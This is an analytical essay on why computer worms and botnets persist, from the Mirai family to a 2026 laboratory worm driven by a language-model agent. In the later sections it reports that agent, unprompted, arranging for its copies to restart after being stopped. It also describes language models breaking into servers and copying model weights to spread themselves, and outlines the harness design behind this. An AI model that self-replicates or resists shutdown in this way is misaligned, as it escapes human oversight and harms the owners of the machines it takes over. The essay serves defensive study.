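The SIS model can describe this rivalry. Suppose that several botnets attack the same devices and that a device can have only one infection at a time. Let y be the share of devices that any botnet has infected. If botnet A has infection rate β and cleanup rate δ, the number of its devices grows at this rate:

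β(1 − y) − δ

Botnet A's size is steady only if the share of free devices, 1 − y, equals δ/β. Two botnets with different ratios cannot both be steady, so the one with the lower ratio eventually displaces the other.

In an invented example, botnet A has a β of 0.5 per day and a δ of 0.2, and it settles at 60% of the devices. Then botnet B arrives with a better exploit, a β of 0.8 and the same δ. B raises the total to 75%, which leaves too few uninfected devices to sustain A, so A halves about every nine days. Anyone tracking only A would report that it was shrinking, although more devices are infected than before. If the police now remove B completely while A still has 1% of the devices, A would need about two weeks to regain half of its old size.

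Each botnet can infect some devices that its rivals can't. An exploit for an unusual device gives an operator a supply of machines that no other botnet is using, which may be why operators attack presentation systems and smart home controllers. This advantage ends as soon as rivals copy the exploit.

### Aisuru, Kimwolf and the takedowns of 2026

Kimwolf, first active in October 2025, is an Android variant of Aisuru, which descends from Mirai. It gets into homes through residential proxy services, which route their customers' traffic through household internet connections. From there it attacks devices on which a maintenance service called Android Debug Bridge has been left open. The Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets both carried out record-breaking attacks in late 2025.

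On 21 May 2026, two months after the US took down the control servers of Aisuru and Kimwolf, the FBI announced the arrest of a Canadian man charged with running Kimwolf. Censys checked the Aisuru servers listed in ThreatFox, a public database to which volunteers report control servers. Only 9% of the reported addresses remained active after the takedown, but within four months the number of known Aisuru servers was more than twice what it had been before.

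Censys warns that volunteers' reports are a rough guide. Publicity about a takedown may also lead more people to look for servers and report them. More importantly, the number of control servers can rise without more devices being infected, because an operator who expects seizures has good reason to rent more servers for the same botnet.

Nokia, a network company that took part in the takedown, reported that Kimwolf's record-breaking attacks slowed afterward. But it also reported that Kimwolf had split into more than 20 competing botnets, and that the number of devices taking part in attacks each day had risen from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million. A larger share of the traffic now came from Brazil and a smaller share from the United States. The proxy networks' servers recovered within weeks.

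The takedown itself probably did not cause an eightfold increase. Operators may have been collecting devices anyway, and a count of active devices depends on how many attacks people order that day. The split is easier to connect to the takedown, because the devices remained vulnerable and the strongest competitor was gone.

Censys also counted the devices whose Android Debug Bridge is open to the internet. That number fell by more than 500 immediately after the takedown and has since returned to roughly its level of a year earlier. This is weak evidence about Kimwolf, because a fall of 500 is tiny compared with a botnet of a million devices, and a botnet that works from inside home networks can reach devices that internet scans can't find.

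The takedowns shortened the lives of some botnets and may have prevented some very large attacks. But the Mirai family survived because other operators had the same code and could find the same devices, many of which nobody can patch. Code can also outlast its botnet in other families. For example, the operators of AndroxGh0st, a newer botnet, reused parts of Mozi.

### Who did the adapting

Mirai's code has never found a flaw or written an exploit by itself. A new exploit in a Mirai descendant is usually the work of at least three groups of people:

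- A researcher finds the flaw and often publishes code that demonstrates it. Both of the recent flaws that Zerobot used had public demonstration code. For the D-Link flaw that tuxnokill used, the researchers had posted theirs and later removed it.
- An operator adapts the code, puts it into a version of Mirai and releases it. Nigam describes operators taking exploits from a public collection to find out how many more devices each would bring.
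- Other operators copy what works. By 2020 the Huawei exploit had spread to Mirai, Mozi and Gafgyt.

Researchers also affected which flaws the botnets could use, by deciding whether to publish demonstration code. Al Alsadi interviewed 16 people who write such code and found that their decision depended on their motives, their ethical views and their dealings with the manufacturer.

A device infected with Hajime had a fixed list of attacks until the botnet's operator changed it. When he sent no updates for four and a half months, the botnet gained no attack vectors and stayed the same size. From 18 March to 31 May 2018, he published 50 changes to the list of current files, including 47 new program files. Both spikes in Hajime's size came after he added an exploit.

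When many operators work separately, the others continue if one gives up or goes to prison, and they can reuse exploits that worked. Operators try many exploits, most of which fail, and the few good ones spread, somewhat like natural selection. This process depends on people reading about flaws and copying code, which took hours in the fastest recorded case and years in others.

The number of people able to make Mirai variants may be growing. Lefton thinks an inexperienced attacker can reuse old Mirai code with slight changes or improve it with AI tools, though he does not say that Zerobot's operators used AI.

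### How much the passwords still do

Many members of the Mirai family barely use exploits, which is the strongest reason to doubt that exploits are the reason the family has lasted. In their 2023 study, Al Alsadi and colleagues ran 11,893 programs that decoy devices in Japan had collected between 2018 and 2021, up to four years after the family turned to exploits. About 78% attacked no particular flaw and only searched the internet for devices with weak logins. In the 2022 study, 5,631 programs used password guessing, six times as many as contained the most common exploit.

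Operators with many exploits still guess passwords. Nigam's variant had 18 exploits, along with several factory passwords that Unit 42 had not seen before. Evooo1Bot guesses passwords for SSH, the encrypted successor to Telnet. Censys still describes most of Mirai's descendants as relying on simple password guessing, and in July 2026 it found 117,000 fibre-optic routers that exposed their login page to the internet. It does not report how many still accepted the factory password.

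The 78% probably overstates the role of password guessing. Many of the decoys offered Telnet, so they attracted programs that look for Telnet. Each program ran for only five minutes in an isolated environment, which can miss attacks that start later or on an operator's command. One operator may also release dozens of nearly identical programs, so the share of programs doesn't measure the share of infected devices. A single program with a good exploit might infect more devices than a hundred that guess passwords.

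On the available evidence, Mirai's family would probably have survived for years with factory passwords alone, since they were enough for the first botnet and most of the later programs still depended on them. This is uncertain because there is no count of infected devices by vector for the whole family. Without exploits, the family would have been smaller and would have missed devices such as MikroTik routers with sensible passwords and old software. Exploits seem to have mattered most to individual operators, who used them to reach devices before their rivals did.

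## A laboratory worm that devises its own attacks

People supplied every exploit in Mirai's descendants. The worm built by Guan and colleagues uses a language model to work out an attack for each machine and to try another if the first fails. It carries written guidance on common techniques and a searchable collection of published flaws, but no fixed list of attacks.

The work appeared as a preprint in June 2026, while it was still under peer review. Guan and colleagues withheld many technical details to keep criminals from copying the design, and they plan to share the code only with vetted researchers. These precautions are sensible, but they make the results hard to check independently.

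### Design

The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it without the company that made it. It dates from 2025 and fits on one graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Models of this size lose track of what they have found, repeat attacks that have already failed and write faulty code. The researchers compensated for these weaknesses with conventional software around the model, called a *harness*, rather than by retraining it. The harness splits an attack into stages, shows the model only what it needs at each stage and keeps a record of earlier findings. Ready-made tools do most of the work of installing a new copy.

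Few machines have this kind of GPU, so a copy on an ordinary machine sends its queries to a copy on a machine that has one. The copies also share any passwords they find and reserve targets so two of them don't attack the same machine at once.

The test network had 33 virtual machines, of which 25 ran Linux, four ran Windows, and four imitated devices such as a printer and a camera. Five of the Linux machines stood in for machines with GPUs. Every machine could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. Each of the 15 runs started with one copy of the worm and lasted seven days without human involvement.

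### 70% of the network, not 73.8%

On average, the worm identified the planted weaknesses in 31.3 machines, took over 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. The average run reached 5.1 generations, where a generation is one step of copying, and two runs reached seven.

The last two averages are the most reliable because the researchers didn't rely only on the worm's logs, which it could alter. They also inspected every machine from outside for signs of a takeover or a running copy. The figure of 31.3 is less reliable because a second language model judged whether any of the agent's guesses matched the planted weakness.

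Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but it took over 23.1 of the 33 machines, which is 70%. The published figure is almost certainly the share taken over among the 31.3 machines whose weakness the agent had identified. Their other percentage, 61.8% for copying, is correct. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats the wrong figure as a share of the network, and Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares* (2026) rounds it to nearly three-quarters. The error is small and doesn't affect the argument.

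### Did it fit its attacks to the target?

Guan and colleagues list the weakness they planted on each machine and how many attacks on it succeeded. Grouping the machines by whether the weakness involved a published software flaw directly tests the worm's main claimed advantage.

| Planted weakness | Machines | Attempts | Takeovers | Success per attempt | Share taken over by the end of a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
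| Published flaw as the way in | 10 | 303 | 106 | 35% | 71% |
| Some other way in, then a published flaw to gain administrator rights | 5 | 156 | 53 | 34% | 71% |
| No published flaw | 18 | 537 | 178 | 33% | 68% |

(A set-up error made one machine impossible to exploit in ten of the runs, and the last column leaves those cases out.)

The agent did about equally well on all three groups. The third includes reused passwords, badly configured services and programming mistakes in custom websites, for which a worm's author could not have prepared a single exploit in advance. This is good evidence that the agent can attack machines that differ from one another. It also means installing every available patch would have left 18 machines vulnerable.

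The proportions come from the researchers' choices, however, so they are no guide to real networks. The list also shows only the planted route, but the agent may sometimes have got in with a password found elsewhere. On at least two machines, the researchers supplied an ordinary login, so the agent only had to gain administrator rights.

There is no comparison with a scripted worm on the same network, though one would have been very useful. A worm with ten well-tested exploits and a list of common passwords might also have taken over much of the network, and in minutes instead of days.

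### Failed attacks and changes of approach

The table adds up to 337 takeovers in 996 attempts, or 34%. Guan and colleagues report a 44% success rate for exploitation, which probably covers only the attempts where the agent had first identified the right weakness.

The agent's success rate varied widely between machines. It took over one web server in all 15 attempts, but succeeded only once in 54 attempts against another, which had the flaw that attackers used against the credit agency Equifax in 2017. It succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts against a Windows server with the flaw that WannaCry used.

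In about two-thirds of the failed exploitations, the agent chose a suitable attack but made a mistake carrying it out, such as a syntax error. In another quarter, it identified the type of weakness to look for but couldn't locate it. These are mostly failures of programming skill, and Guan and colleagues expect them to become rarer as models improve.

The researchers do not report how often the agent changed its approach after a failure, or how often a change led to success. The design suggests that changes were frequent and that the model had help making them. One step in the harness removes failed ideas from the plan. After several failures in a row, the harness forces the agent to try a different explanation, because the model would otherwise keep trying attacks that had no chance of working.

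If a machine resisted one copy of the worm, another copy could also attack it from scratch. The worm made about two attempts per machine in each run, which helped it take over 70% of the network even though each attempt had a one-in-three chance of success. Some of the later successes may have come from learning from earlier failures and others from repetition, but the published results aren't enough to tell which.

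### Three flaws newer than the model

Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The agent gained full control of them in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), well above its average.

The harness gave the agent published information about these flaws, so the agent did not discover them itself. For two of the three, a single document with exploit instructions was enough. Those two only help an attacker who already has a login on the machine. The third, in a programming tool called Marimo, let the agent in from outside, and it succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts.

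The result falls somewhere between a remote update and an attack the worm devised. Other people found the flaw and published instructions, and the agent adapted them to the machine it was attacking. The worm's operator would not need to write or send out an exploit, but someone or something would still have to keep the document collection current. Whether a worm could update the collection itself was not tested, because the test network had no internet connection.

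Guan and colleagues argue that such a worm could attack within hours of a flaw's disclosure. Human attackers sometimes do so already. The paper cites a report that someone exploited the Marimo flaw within ten hours, about as fast as RondoDox at its quickest.

### Running on stolen computers

How long the worm could last depends heavily on its independence from any company or central server. Most of the evidence for that independence comes from a separate test, because the main runs did not require the worm to install its model anywhere. Instead, thirty GPUs outside the network ran the model for all 15 runs. Each copy sent its queries through the copy that had created it, and so on back to the first attacking machine. Switching that machine off would presumably have stopped every copy from reasoning, so the main runs cannot support the claim that the worm has no single point of failure.

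In the separate test, the agent started with full administrator access to the five GPU machines and tried to install the model on them. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69%. In the main runs, the worm took over these machines in 56 of 65 possible cases. Together, these rates suggest that a worm of this kind might have gained, in each run, about three machines able to run its model. That is enough to keep going in principle, but nobody has shown the whole process in one run.

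Machines of this kind may be scarce in practice. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years and that most could run the model. But a shipped GPU isn't necessarily in a machine that a worm can reach and break into.

The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half of the network because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, whereas Code Red and Blaster grew exponentially. The shared GPUs could handle only about ten queries at a time per run, which may have limited growth regardless of the number of copies. The GPUs also gave the worm more computing power at the start than an attacker with one GPU would have.

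### Nobody fought back

Nobody patched, cleaned or disconnected a machine during the 15 main runs, and no machine had antivirus or monitoring software that could respond. The averages therefore describe an outbreak's growth phase and can't be used to estimate its half-life.

The runs support the claim that one patch would not protect the whole network, but the researchers did not test the more widely repeated claim that patching can't stop the worm. Tom Vazdar, who teaches AI and cybersecurity at the Open Institute of Technology, said in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026), "Patch one hole, and it finds another." Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet* likewise reports that the worm can attack a repaired machine again through other flaws. However, the researchers list one planned route into each machine, so closing it might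 well have kept the worm out.

The closest thing to a test of cleanup was accidental. In one extra run, Guan and colleagues left a file with administrator passwords for the test network in the worm's code. The worm found the passwords and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop every copy by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and caused a second wave. They excluded this run from the averages.

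We would expect a second wave when people remove a worm without changing the passwords it uses. It also resembles the scenario Staniford and colleagues described in 2002, in which a worm breaks out again from a few survivors. But this worm had credentials for nearly everything, so the speed of its return is not typical.

In two other cases the agent, without being asked, arranged for its copy to start again after someone stopped it. This could affect how long an outbreak lasts more than a new exploit would. Hajime needed an update from its operator before some of its copies could survive a restart. An agent that can work out such methods by itself could lower the cleanup rate as well as raise the infection rate, but two cases are too few to show how reliably it would do so.

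### What outside experts made of it

Michael Agee, an information technology lecturer at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that the study was "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment." He thought even basic monitoring could have detected some of the worm's scanning and repeated attacks. Guan and colleagues largely agree. They deliberately left out features that would hide the worm, but warn that an attacker could use the same model to plan how to avoid detection.

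*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rates the experiment as stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. It also lists measures that would still interrupt the spread: dividing the network into separate parts, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and patching.

Trevor Horwitz, security chief at TrustNet, told TechTarget that old systems and inconsistent settings make real networks harder to spread through. This argument is less convincing than his point about security software. Inconsistent settings would probably break a scripted exploit, but the agent exploited that kind of weakness on 18 machines.

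### Comparable tests

A month before the Toronto preprint, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether agents could break into a web server, copy an entire language model onto it and start the model there. The Toronto runs mostly left this part out. Each server had one simple weakness and no defences, and the researchers told the agent where the server was.

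The best open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts. A larger model from the same family succeeded in 9 of 47, and Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model, in 29 of 36. Claude can't copy itself because its developer keeps its parameters private, so it installed the larger Qwen model instead. These figures exclude refusals, and the larger Qwen model refused 77 of 124 times.

In a demonstration with Qwen3.6-27B, one instruction led to a chain of three successful copies on rented machines in the United States, Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, much faster than the Toronto worm, but it involved only one known target at a time. Air and colleagues stopped the experiment there and do not report how many such chains failed.

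For a worm to persist under the SIS model, each copy must on average produce at least one more copy before the machine's owner removes it. At a success rate of 33%, that would take about three attempts. When each new copy had to launch the next attack by itself, the larger Qwen model succeeded in only 2 of 32 runs, which would mean 16 attempts. At 30 to 60 minutes each, even 16 attempts would take less than a day. Finding enough suitable machines is probably harder, and Air and colleagues also consider it the likely main bottleneck.

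The models are improving quickly. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 2 of 36 attempts. Early open-weight models did worse still. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites an earlier study in which none of eight could exploit a real, recently published flaw, though the gap to commercial models has since narrowed. These tests, like Anthropic's of October 2026, measured whether an agent can spread, not how long it would last against people trying to remove it.

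The most relevant real attack that Guan and colleagues cite is a spying campaign, not a worm, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude model for 80% to 90% of the work, including writing exploits and collecting passwords, but people still made four to six important decisions per campaign. The attackers also depended on a commercial service that Anthropic could withdraw, which a worm with its own copy of an open-weight model would not need.

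## The argument from scripted worms to AI agents, premise by premise

Nobody has tested how long a worm driven by an AI agent would last against people trying to remove it. A forecast therefore has to lean on the record of *scripted worms*, whose vectors people wrote. The argument from that record has five steps:

1. Worms with more vectors, or with remote updates, lasted longer than worms without them.
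2. Those features caused the longer life.
3. An AI agent that devises its own attacks has the same advantage to a greater degree.
4. Defenders cannot close vectors as fast as the agent finds them.
5. So outbreaks of a worm driven by such an agent would last longer.

Someone who gave each of the first four steps an independent 70% chance of being right would put the chance that all four are right at 24%. That is not the probability of the conclusion, because an AI worm might last for reasons that no earlier worm had. A false step would therefore weaken the case for the conclusion without refuting it.

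### Premise 1: worms with more vectors or with updates lasted longer

Conficker is the main evidence that worms with several attack vectors last longer. Its second version had three vectors, and nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. Blaster had one exploit, and a network telescope's daily count of it fell by 96% in a year.

Half a dozen worms is a small sample, though, and Blaster and WannaCry both stayed around for years with a single exploit. The evidence for Nimda, which had five vectors, covers only about eight months.

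Comparing versions of Conficker avoids many of the differences between separate worms. Variant B, which had three attack vectors, soon outgrew variant A, which had one. This is good evidence that the extra vectors made the outbreak bigger, but weaker evidence about their effect on how long it lasted, because Asghari and colleagues pooled the two variants when they measured the decline.

Variant C, which could not infect new machines, shrank quickly while A and B together kept growing. Variant A had only one vector, so this comparison is between worms that could spread and one that couldn't. It does not show that a worm with three vectors lasts longer than a worm with one.

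The evidence that updates helped worms last is even weaker. Conficker's variant C had the best update channel of any version and shrank the fastest. New exploits enlarged Hajime only temporarily, and it then survived for years on the vectors it already had. Update channels were also used to shut down Mozi and, for a time, Emotet. Extra vectors probably helped some worms last, but there is no good reason in the record to think that updates did.

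### Premise 2: those features caused the longer life

In the SIS model, a vector that still works after a patch lets the worm reinfect cleaned machines. Microsoft's reports show that Conficker attempted this inside companies, mostly with guessed passwords or a user's own access rights.

Neglect could also explain why these worms lasted, since a worm does not need a second vector to stay on a computer that nobody cleans. Software piracy was a strong predictor of Conficker's national peaks, and some customers ignored repeated warnings from their internet providers. Both explanations can hold, because a worm's attack vectors largely determine how many machines it reaches, while neglect determines how long each one stays infected.

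Two other problems are harder to answer. People who write worms with several vectors may also be more skilled in other ways that help a worm last. Conficker B, for example, shut down antivirus products as well as spreading in new ways. Lasting longer could also lead to more vectors, because operators add exploits to code that already works. Mirai's descendants had dozens of exploits by 2020 partly because the family had survived its first years. Long-lived families would therefore have more exploits even if the exploits did nothing to prolong them.

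The Hajime measurements largely avoid both problems because Herwig and colleagues counted the same botnet before and after its operator added an exploit. The causal claim is therefore strong for an outbreak's size but much weaker for its length, because the gain did not last.

### Was patching ever enough?

The argument from scripted worms to AI agents depends on how different the two are. Guan and colleagues see a sharp difference, writing that every earlier worm had a finite set of flaws to exploit and that patching those flaws "sufficed to interrupt their spread". This could mean that patching every machine would have stopped each worm, or that the patches people actually installed did stop it.

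| Worm | Would patching every machine have stopped it? | Did the patches people installed stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code Red I | Yes | No, it slowed but came back every month |
| Blaster | Yes | No, it was still on computers two years later |
| WannaCry | Yes | No, the patch was months old, and a kill switch stopped the first outbreak |
| Nimda | No, it also used shared folders and old back doors | No, infections were roughly level after eight months |
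| Conficker B | No, it also used passwords and USB sticks | No, infections peaked two years after the patch |
| The original Mirai | No, it needed no software flaw | There was no flaw to patch |

The claim is false for three of the six worms in the first sense and for all six in the second. Guan and colleagues give a counterexample themselves, noting that WannaCry and NotPetya caused global disruption through a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

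More charitably, "interrupt" could mean "slow down". Repairs did cut Code Red's initial rate of spread by more than half. But patching would probably slow an AI worm too, since each repaired weakness leaves it fewer ways in.

Press accounts have made the contrast sharper. Nimda in 2001 and Conficker B had no single fix, but Fortune says the Toronto worm is worse than earlier ones because patching a single flaw can't stop it. Nicolas Papernot, who led the project, similarly says in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) that there is "no longer a single software fix". The University of Toronto describes the traditional worm as one that fails when it meets a defence it wasn't programmed to beat. This is true of an individual copy, but Mirai's operators kept supplying new programs.

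Scripted worms were therefore harder to stop by patching than Guan and colleagues suggest. This makes the record of scripted worms more relevant to AI worms, but it also reduces the advantage of an AI agent over a script.

### Premise 3: an agent has the same advantage to a greater degree

Skilled attackers can tailor an attack to one organisation, but each target takes them time. A scripted worm reaches many machines with little effort but infects only those vulnerable to its exploits. Guan and colleagues argue that an AI worm avoids this trade-off. They write that a worm with a large library of exploits can try them all, but does not generally reinterpret unclear evidence or build a new attack from what it has observed. Their agent did about as well on machines without a published flaw as on machines with one.

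David Lie, a Toronto computer scientist who reviewed the paper but did not work on it, says in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that earlier worms could only follow their designer's instructions, whereas this one "can learn". Its copies keep notes on their attempts and share the passwords they find, but the language model itself does not change during an outbreak.

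Human operators have already done a good deal of adapting. RondoDox had more than 80 exploits, and its operators used one within 12 hours of the flaw's disclosure. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, told Live Science that the Toronto worm's intelligence lies in how quickly it chooses and orders attacks on known vulnerabilities, not in finding new ones. Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet told TechTarget that AI worms build on familiar problems, such as poorly divided networks and weak control of user accounts.

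The main difference is that an operator adapts a worm to a type of device, while an agent adapts it to each machine. A single exploit can work on hundreds of thousands of identical home routers, so there is little to gain from studying them one by one. The agent's flexibility should help considerably on company networks, probably more than anywhere else, because they are more varied. But outbreaks have also been easiest to end there, because companies have staff who can respond. Many of the longest-lasting infections have been on machines that nobody looks after.

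Errors reduce the advantage further. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, a security company that specialises in threats from AI, told The Star that AI systems are "unpredictable and clumsy" and that their odd behaviour can set off security defences. In the Toronto tests, the agent's success rate was 72% for gaining administrator rights on a machine it could already use and 63% for attacks on network services, but only 34% to 49% for web applications, Windows administrator rights and passwords. The password result matters most here, because passwords kept Conficker and Mirai spreading to machines that no patch could protect. The agent's success with passwords depended largely on whether it had already found the right one on another machine.

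The usual reply is that errors matter little when a worm can try again on someone else's computer, and that better models will make fewer of them. Both points are reasonable, but monitoring software is good at detecting repeated attempts, so a clumsy worm is more likely to be caught on a monitored network.

#### The cost of needing a large computer

An infected router could run all of Hajime but not the Toronto worm's language model. A worm that needs that much computing power may grow differently. The Toronto worm gained roughly three new machines a day at first, and the limited capacity of the shared GPUs may have kept it from growing exponentially.

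Suppose this limit is real, so that the worm gains g machines a day however many copies it has. If I is the number of infected machines and owners clean a share δ of them per day, then:

dI/dt = g − δI

The number of infected machines settles at g/δ. With g = 3, about six machines would be infected if the average infection lasted two days, and about 30 if it lasted ten. Unlike the SIS model, this one has no threshold below which the worm dies out. The worm would keep returning as long as a machine running the AI model remained.

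Once defenders find and disconnect the machines that run the model, g drops to zero and the other copies can't plan more attacks. Code Red didn't have this weakness, because every infected server could attack by itself. An AI worm could reduce this weakness by capturing more GPU machines, which would also raise g.

Instead of releasing an AI agent, an operator could use AI to write exploits and put them into an ordinary worm, a possibility that GovAI examined. That worm would spread at network speed, run on any device and make fewer mistakes than an agent. It couldn't deal with an unfamiliar machine by itself, but its operator could send it new exploits much faster than Mirai's operators did. So the agent's advantage over scripted worms may shrink as AI improves both.

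### Premise 4: defenders cannot close vectors as fast as the agent finds them

Recent figures on patching support this premise. They mostly cover flaws that attackers are known to have used, as catalogued by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. SecurityWeek (2026) reports from Verizon's annual study of data breaches that organisations fully fixed a smaller share of these flaws in 2025 than in 2024, and took longer to do it. Qualys, which supplied more than a billion repair records for the study, adds in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that 9% of the cases had no near-term prospect of repair (Abbasi, 2026).

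Attackers have become faster by some measures. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that attacks on a flaw now begin, on average, a week before its patch exists. In 2018, they began an average of 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), which uses a separate catalogue from the security company VulnCheck, reports more mixed results.

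| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catalogued flaws that organisations fully fixed | 38% in 2024 | 26% in 2025 | SecurityWeek |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days in 2024 | 43 days in 2025 | SecurityWeek |
| Cases still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 27% in 2024 | 35% in 2025 | Abbasi |
| Mean time from patch to exploitation | −1 day in 2024 | −7 days in 2025 | Help Net Security |
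| Median time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in early 2026 | Garrity |
| Exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication | 28.9% in 2025 | 23.4% in early 2026 | Garrity |

#### Why minus seven days and 80 days can both be right

A mean is sensitive to a few extreme cases. If attacks on one flaw in ten began 312 days before its patch and attacks on the other nine began 27 days after theirs, the mean would be about −7 days, although 90% of the patches came first. A gap of 312 days is plausible, since an older study cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* found that attacks ran that long on average before disclosure. The negative mean alone is therefore not enough to support Kutscher's conclusion that exploitation "routinely" precedes the patch.

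The dates are also incomplete and unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, collected public records on 3,758 exploited flaws and found a dated patch for only 15.7% of them. Most of the exploitation dates were the days on which a catalogue listed the flaw, which can be years after the first attack. After excluding days on which catalogues added large batches, they had 455 flaws with both dates. The patch came first for 307, exploitation came first for 59, by a median of 7.6 days, and the order was unclear for 89. The figure of 59 is probably too low, because a late listing can make an attack appear to follow a patch that it preceded.

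None of these figures yet reflects a surge in AI attacks. Garrity counted roughly 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with 2024 and 2025. Kutscher does not think 2025 was the year AI directly caused breaches. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploitation more on organisations falling behind with patches than on attackers using AI, though they expect AI to make it worse.

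#### How much patching has to achieve

A worm that uses published flaws, like the Toronto one, gains more from machines that stay unpatched than from attacks before the patch is released. Suppose that each of three flaws is still open on 35% of machines after 28 days. A worm that can exploit one of them can infect 35% of the machines. If the flaws are spread independently, a worm that can exploit any of the three can infect 73%, because only 0.65³, or 27%, of the machines have all three patches. If the same machines lack every patch, the figure stays at 35%. The real figure is presumably in between, and the extra exploits help less the more the missing patches are concentrated on the same machines.

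Neither figure makes defence hopeless. Defenders can end an outbreak without perfect security, although Papernot told The Star that "you have to have a perfectly secure system" to defend against the worm. In the SIS model, a worm dies out when each copy produces, on average, fewer than one new copy before it is removed. If each copy would otherwise infect three machines, defenders could end the outbreak by protecting just over two-thirds of machines or by removing copies just over three times as fast. Only an organisation that cannot tolerate a single intrusion needs a perfect defence.

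Most organisations are still slow to patch. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued new rules for federal agencies and warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes. Garrity describes the target for fixing the most dangerous flaws as three days. According to Qualys data cited in *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026), 60% to 70% of catalogued flaws are still open after seven days, even in organisations with mature security programmes.

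#### Defences that do not depend on the vector

A disconnected machine cannot infect others, no matter how the worm got in. Cancelling stolen passwords and dividing a network into separate parts also work against attacks that nobody foresaw. These defences are the best objection to the premise, because they work even if defenders do not find every vector. The default firewall in Windows XP was a defence of this kind, and it probably did more against Blaster than Microsoft's removal tool.

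Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks and checking every access request, but they tested neither measure. They also expect defenders to have more time than they had against earlier worms, because this one is slower. That may still not be enough. Kutscher reports that intruders in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, twice the length of a Toronto run. But human intruders hide, while the prototype left obvious traces, such as the same new login keys on many machines.

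Skilled attackers can already defeat some of these measures. Mandiant found intruders creating administrator accounts that survived password changes, and malware on network equipment that survived restarts and standard repairs. An agent that could do the same would be much harder to remove. These defences would also do little for the neglected machines that kept Conficker going, because somebody has to notice the worm before disconnecting anything.

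#### Defenders with AI

Lie told Scientific American that the attacking and defending uses of AI are "mirrors of each other", and he wants strong models shared widely so that people can fix weaknesses first. Lahav also expects companies to use AI for patching. There is some evidence that AI can help defenders. *REFN* (2025) describes a system that uses AI to write network filters against newly disclosed flaws in less than a day. In its comparison, patching took at least four days and 22 hours on average, and writing filters by hand took at least three days and six hours. Such a filter would not stop a worm that logs in with a stolen password.

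Sistany doubts that faster tools will close the gap. Recent systems produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in some tests, but organisations still have to check that a patch breaks nothing, adapt it to older versions and persuade customers to install it. He concedes that he has no published cost breakdown to prove that these steps are the bottleneck. The Qualys figures fit his account, at least for installing patches. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days in 2025, but the number of cases grew by 78% and teams closed a smaller share of them.

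Garrity is more optimistic. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that he could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, about the same proportion as for flaws in general. He infers that AI currently gives defenders the advantage. However, his company sells security data, and the exploited share may still rise. The premise is so far plausible for patching but unproven for defence as a whole.

### Premise 5: its outbreaks would last longer

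Whether this conclusion follows depends on which lifespan it refers to and which worm is used for comparison. An AI worm's *growth phase* would probably be longer than Code Red's, since the Toronto worm needed days to do what Code Red did in hours. But it would be longer because the worm is slow, not because it is resilient, and it should shorten as models become faster.

The *half-life* is the measure that matters most for persistence, and an agent has limited room to improve it on neglected machines, where an infection can already last until the computer breaks. An agent could make more difference where people do clean their machines, by finding another way back in. It might also attract more attention than Conficker did, because the owner of an expensive GPU machine is likely to notice someone else's language model running on it.

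*Operator control* may stop being relevant. Guan and colleagues designed a worm with no central server for police to seize, although the main test runs still relied on outside GPUs. A worm that accepted no commands at all also couldn't be shut down the way Mozi was, because there would be no channel for sending a removal program. But without new documents about published flaws, its information would become outdated, and only machines with old weaknesses would remain easy targets.

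The conclusion is most plausible for the *life of the family*. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and other operators could reuse a published harness as they reused Mirai's code. Mike Wilkes of the security company Aikido told TechTarget that he presumes attackers are already building such tools, while Horwitz thinks it far from certain that a similar worm will appear soon. But Mirai's family has lasted ten years without an agent, so a long-lived family of AI worms would not by itself show that it lasted because of the agent.

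These lifespans could also become harder to measure. Researchers recognised Conficker by the web addresses it called and Blaster by the order in which it scanned. A worm that chose its own targets, wrote its own attacks and called no fixed address might leave no common pattern for researchers to count infections by. The prototype did leave such a pattern, but it made no attempt to hide.
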